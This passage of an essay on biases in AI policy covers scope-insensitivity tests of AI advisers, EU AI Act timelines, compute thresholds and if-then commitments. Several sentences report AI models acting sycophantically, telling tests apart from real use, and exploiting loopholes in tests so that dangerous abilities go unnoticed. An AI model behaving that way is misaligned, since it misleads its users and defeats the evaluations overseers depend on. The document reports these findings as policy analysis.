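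In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) tested six models for scope insensitivity. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes at a stated yearly tax. The researchers varied the tax, the household's income, the improvement in water quality and the area it covered, and collected 16,200 votes. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 trials of the first round, even when a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year for five years. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price in some cases, but in five of eight comparisons their votes implied a lower value for a whole region than for the local area inside it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope test that the researchers could score.

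The newest models' answers were still far from proportional. For a household earning $75,000, Sonnet 5's votes implied that a one-step improvement was worth $1,155 a year in the local area and $1,463 in the whole region, which was about 25 times as large. That is an elasticity of about 0.07. The votes implied a value of $462 for one distant area of the same size on its own, yet adding about 24 more areas to the local one raised the total by only $308. A limited income explains some of why the value rose so little, and a household may care mostly about nearby water. In the original survey of people, the average value did not rise with area; it was $316 for the local area and $300 for the region.

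Sonnet 5's values were also about four times the human averages, and Terra's were about six times. Nobody knows the true value of the water, so these gaps do not prove the models wrong, but an agency that used their figures would approve far more expensive programmes. As Alexander and Kling point out, the tests show only that a model's answers are coherent, and a model could pass by applying a learned rule of thumb.

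Models' responses to numbers of lives can depend on whether they receive a dilemma as text or as a picture. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. With text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose from 1:10 to 10:1. When similar dilemmas were shown as pictures, their responses often hardly changed with the ratio.

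A more capable model isn't always less sensitive to irrelevant details. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the context of a choice affected a large model in Google's Gemma family about three times as much as a small one. *SyPS* (2026) measured how strongly social cues in a question push models to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. The largest model it tested was the least affected on average, but models of similar size differed widely. If an official mentions their own opinion when asking for advice, the model may therefore repeat it.

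Officials can also use Alexander and Kling's method to check an AI adviser with little effort. They can put the same question to the model in separate conversations, changing only the number of people affected and leaving out their own view. If the model recommends about the same budget for 2,000 people as for 200,000, they should ask why before using the recommendation.

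## Decisions about governing AI

A misjudged number does harm only when it changes a decision. In AI governance, scope insensitivity could distort how much a government spends to prevent rare catastrophes. Exponential growth bias could distort when the government starts making a rule, where it sets a threshold and how soon it revises both.

### Spending on rare catastrophes

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. A hospital programme will certainly save 100 lives. An AI safety programme will halve the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The safety programme saves an expected 5,000 lives, fifty times as many as the hospital programme.

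If officials' concern had a scope elasticity of 0.2, about the level in the British flood survey, they would still choose the hospital programme. Ten million lives are 100,000 times as many as 100, but at that elasticity they feel only ten times as important, because 100,000^0.2 is 10. Reducing the risk of losing them by 1 in 2,000 would seem worth only 1/200 as much as the hospital programme. Officials would correctly choose the risk reduction at any elasticity above about 0.66, so only a strong bias would change this decision.

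A wrong probability can also change which programme seems better. If the safety programme lowered the risk by only 1 in 200,000, it would save 50 lives in expectation, and the hospital programme would be better. There is no record of such disasters from which to estimate the probability, and multiplying a tiny guessed probability by enormous stakes raises the problem of fanaticism again.

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) explains why societies might neglect rare global catastrophes. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people deplete a shared resource because each gains by using it. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that, as when a fishing village sees its catch shrink and agrees on limits, but they have no such experience with rare global catastrophes.

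Wiener partly blames what he calls the unavailability heuristic. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and they have no examples of these disasters to recall. He also blames mass numbing, which is the weak response to large numbers of victims. Another cause he gives is underdeterrence, since the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company if the disaster would leave no court to hear the case.

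Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, though the public usually worries more than experts about familiar dangers. AI may be a partial exception because, as Roy-Stang and Davies point out, a film about killer robots gives people an example to recall, which could make them think AI more dangerous. The psychology of memory therefore doesn't clearly predict that people will worry too little about AI.

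Wiener thinks the best argument for precaution against catastrophes is that people cannot learn from them, not that the risks are uncertain. When a risk is merely uncertain, a regulator can often try a rule, watch what happens and correct it. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe may increase the risk of another.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, argue that governments often should not try to eliminate a catastrophic risk. For example, a ban on deepwater drilling would remove one source of disasters, but they think such bans will often be undesirable. Their argument is weaker for extinction, because no one would be left to write better rules afterwards, as people can after an oil spill.

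### Growth while a rule is on its way

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it will be 2^(24/*d*) times as large by the time a rule that takes 24 months to apply comes into force. The table applies this formula to three doubling times that METR has published for the task time horizon. The straight-line column shows what a planner would expect if they assumed that each doubling period added the same amount as the first. The last two columns assume logistic growth with ceilings of 50 and 5 times the starting value.

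| Doubling time | Straight line | Exponential | Ceiling of 50 times | Ceiling of 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 4.7 times | 13 times | 11 times | 3.8 times |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.6 times | 48 times | 25 times | 4.6 times |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 9.2 times | about 290 times | 43 times | 4.9 times |

With the doubling time rounded to seven months, exponential growth gives about 11 times the starting value. If growth stops at five times the starting value, the planner's straight line is the better forecast. The doubling times are also uncertain. METR's interval for the middle doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of between 23 and 113 times.

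When growth is exponential, halving the lead time reduces the growth factor during that time to its square root, from 290 to 17 or from 13 to 3.6. A faster procedure therefore helps most when growth is fastest, and officials can adopt one without deciding which forecast is right.

The European Union's AI Act took two years to go from entry into force to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to INNOQ's *Article 113 — Entry into Force and Application*. Duties for new general-purpose models began a year later, but Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* explains that the European Commission could not impose penalties until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply.

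The Commission can now demand information, examine models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports.

Measured horizons probably grew at least 24-fold over those two years. They started below the 40 minutes measured for OpenAI's o1, which was released that December, and reached at least 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview. A doubling time of 196 days implies only 13-fold growth, so it was too long for this period. The measurements can't show whether growth was closer to 48-fold or 290-fold, because METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models.

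A duty to document a model or report a serious accident applies equally well to a more capable model, so the Act is not 24 times out of date. Growth matters more when a rule contains a number or depends on a limit in what AI could do when the rule was written. The 24 months also exclude the time spent drafting the Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than five years before enforcement, and legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models only during the negotiations.

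The drafters of the EU AI Act cited rapid technological progress as a reason for applying its rules on general-purpose models a year before most others (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Early application of the AI Act*). Legislators later postponed many of the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps employers choose staff, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (EU AI Act, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The lead time for those duties is now 40 months, in which a quantity that doubles every 196 days grows about 74-fold.

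### Acting before the evidence arrives

Starting earlier would shorten the delay, but an early rule rests on less evidence. David Collingridge described this trade-off, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and industries depend on the technology that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes show up quickly.

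*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge's problem and the evidence dilemma are separate problems, and both now apply to AI. Even if evidence appeared as soon as harm began, people would already depend on the technology, so Collingridge's problem would remain. Keeping AI easy to change would not resolve the evidence dilemma either. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that safety testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

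Fast growth worsens the evidence dilemma even for people who understand exponential growth. If a study takes 18 months from first experiment to publication and the horizon doubles every 196 days, the best models at publication will handle tasks about seven times as long as the tested models could. Findings that AI cannot do something dangerous go out of date fastest, while findings that it can do so usually hold for later models too.

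How long a government should wait for evidence before regulating AI depends heavily on whether it could repair the harm. Waiting brings useful evidence about online fraud, and society can probably bear the harm done in the meantime. Conclusive evidence about the disasters that concern Wiener would come too late to prevent them.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose different timing for different policies. Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be triggered when a model first demonstrates a dangerous ability, before it goes on sale. They think help for workers can follow measured job losses, but that governments must prepare sooner because the funds and training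 programmes take years to set up. They give priority to investments that would be useful however quickly AI advances, such as government staff who can test AI systems.

### A fixed threshold under growth

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes how the EU's AI Act identifies the most powerful general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications, and its developer then has extra duties. In July 2024, official reports showed one model available in the EU above this threshold, and outside estimates added a few more.

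In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how many released models would pass the threshold by the end of each year. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the same way as it was divided from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used most of the training compute. They then counted the models above the threshold in each of 1,000 simulations.

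| End of year | Median number above 10²⁵ | 90 per cent interval | Median number above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 18–27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 32–64 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 51–119 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 76–201 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 103–306 | 81 |

The number of models rises by more each year, but its growth is not exponential, because the yearly growth factor falls from 1.96 to 1.41. An official who saw the count go from 23 to 45 and added 22 every year would expect 111 models in 2028. Multiplying by 1.96 every year would instead give about 340. The straight-line forecast is closer to the projected median, and it is the only one of the two inside the interval. Even if computing power grows exponentially, the number of models a regulator must supervise may not.

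Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell within their intervals. However, they had based its settings on data from 2017 to 2023, so this is a weaker test than a true forecast. Their data also leave out obscure models, which probably makes the medians too low. But they count some models that will never be available in the EU, which the law won't cover.

A threshold can still be sound when more models cross it. If training on that scale makes a model risky, 165 such models need more supervision than 23, and the regulator needs more staff. The threshold fails when the relation between computing power and danger changes. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A model below the threshold may therefore gain abilities that once required more computing power, while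 many models above it fall far behind the leading ones. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower the threshold.

### Rules that need less guesswork

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event appears, so it does not require anyone to predict when that will happen. For example, a company might promise to withhold a model if tests show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

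The company does have to allow time to respond, because a commitment that ignores growth could be triggered as planned and still come too late. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and becomes necessary when AI can complete 40-hour tasks. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 196 days, work has to start when it reaches about 21 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, work has to start at about 10 hours.

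The promise also depends on tests that detect the capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that models exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic "trip wires" work, because AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown difficult benchmarks without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. They would instead have concrete signs, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, prompt a reassessment rather than a fixed response. This is more flexible, but it lets back in some of the intuition that committing in advance is meant to exclude.

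A company can also withdraw its promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge could protect the decision to pause from people's poor sense of fast growth, but not from commercial pressure. A law that binds every developer reduces that pressure. Legislators can weaken a law too, as the postponed high-risk duties show, but they must do so through a public procedure.

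An indexed threshold rises as the largest AI models grow. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would cover every new model trained in the next three months that uses at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the largest existing model. They project a steady median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with intervals around those medians running from 6 to 35. The regulator can plan its staffing without forecasting the size of future models.

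If a threshold rises with the computing power used to train leading models, a model can escape the rule without becoming safer. That computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a model as large as today's leader would fall below the threshold after about a year and a half. An indexed threshold suits a duty to tell the government about the newest models, but it works poorly for a fixed danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous once larger models exist.

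A scheduled review makes officials reconsider a rule on a set date. The 2024 text of the AI Act requires the Commission to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. A quantity that doubles every 196 days grows about 175-fold in four years. A legislature could instead require a review whenever the horizon had quadrupled. That would mean a review every 13 months if the horizon doubled every 196 days, or every six months if it doubled every 89 days. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments would be too slow if AI capable of transforming society arrives in the late 2020s.

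A review leaves the old rule in place if politicians can't agree on a new one. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This limits the damage from a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but renewal can become routine. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 made 14 of them permanent. A useful rule can also lapse if legislators deadlock. A sunset clause therefore makes more sense for a costly reporting requirement than for protection against irreversible harm.

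### The cost of acting too early

People expected endless acceleration long before AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams based a general law of technological progress on the doubling of coal extraction. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, and a government that had prepared for this would have wasted its effort.

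A legislature could make the same mistake with AI. It might create a strict licensing system because it expects the horizon to grow 290-fold in two years, but growth might stop at five times the starting value. Sarma and colleagues list the likely harms of premature regulation. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups, developers may stop sharing models openly, and defenders may lose useful tools. Some researchers never begin their projects, and nobody can measure how many results are lost as a consequence.

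Scope insensitivity can lead to too much regulation as well as too little. If a rule delays by one year a medicine that would save 10,000 people annually, 10,000 people die who would have been saved, and nobody can identify them. Because such harms are spread over many people and appear late, officials may underestimate them compared with a vivid disaster.

A simple calculation shows how an official could weigh the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that fast growth continues, *L* the loss if it does and there is no rule, and *C* the cost of a rule that proves unnecessary. If the rule would prevent the whole loss at little cost when growth continues, acting early has the higher expected value when

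*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If continued growth without an early rule would cause a loss nine times the rule's cost, a 10 per cent chance of that growth is enough to justify the rule. If the rule would prevent only half the loss, the chance has to exceed 18 per cent. An official can therefore support an early rule while thinking that growth will probably flatten.

Sarma and colleagues object that people who appeal to catastrophic risks can defend almost any amount of precaution. This formula has that weakness, because a large enough *L* justifies a rule at any probability above zero. Lowering *C* is a safer way to justify acting early. A government laboratory that tests AI models costs far less than a licensing system and remains useful if progress slows. Collingridge recommended a similar approach.

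### Other reasons for slow rules

Governments may regulate AI slowly even when they judge the numbers correctly, because a company or country that accepts limits may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to be first. This explanation fits badly with exponential growth bias, because a government that expected slow progress would have less reason to race.

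Politicians and companies can calculate a risk correctly and still do too little about it because of their incentives. Politicians may face complaints about a rule before the next election, while its benefits come later or consist of preventing disasters. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has a financial reason to ignore any damage beyond what would bankrupt it.

Some of the delay may come from disagreement. Fisher and Severini trace much of the dispute about transformative AI to assumptions about history and technology that technical knowledge can't settle. People differ over whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead predictions should reach and what path technology follows in the long run. Sarma and colleagues add that two officials who accept the same forecast can still choose differently, because they have different aims or tolerate different risks.

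Officials may also be waiting because the pace of AI progress is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Would correctly calculated growth make officials act sooner? | Where rules should come soonest |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Yes | Where officials are good at estimating growth |
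| Competition | No | Where rivals accept the same limits |
| Incentives | No | Where decision-makers would bear the cost of a disaster |
| Disagreement | Probably not | Where officials share assumptions about technology |
| Uncertainty | Only if it also narrowed the range of forecasts | Where measurements are most reliable |

The AI Act's drafters brought some dates forward because technology was moving fast, and the Commission proposed postponing others because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. This history is not enough to identify bias as a cause of the changes.

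An experiment could separate bias from the other causes. Researchers would give AI policymakers the same starting value, doubling time and warning about a possible ceiling, but show the calculated results to only a random half. All the policymakers would then choose a date for a rule to take effect. If those who saw the results chose earlier dates, it would mean that errors in arithmetic had led the others to choose later ones. The difference might be modest, since better estimates of growth had small and uncertain effects on support for restrictions in the coronavirus studies.

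Researchers could test policymakers for scope insensitivity by asking them to set a budget for preventing an AI failure and varying only the number of people it would harm. Equal budgets for 2,000 and 200,000 people would be evidence of bias if the money could protect more people in the larger group and the policymakers had said beforehand that each person should count equally.
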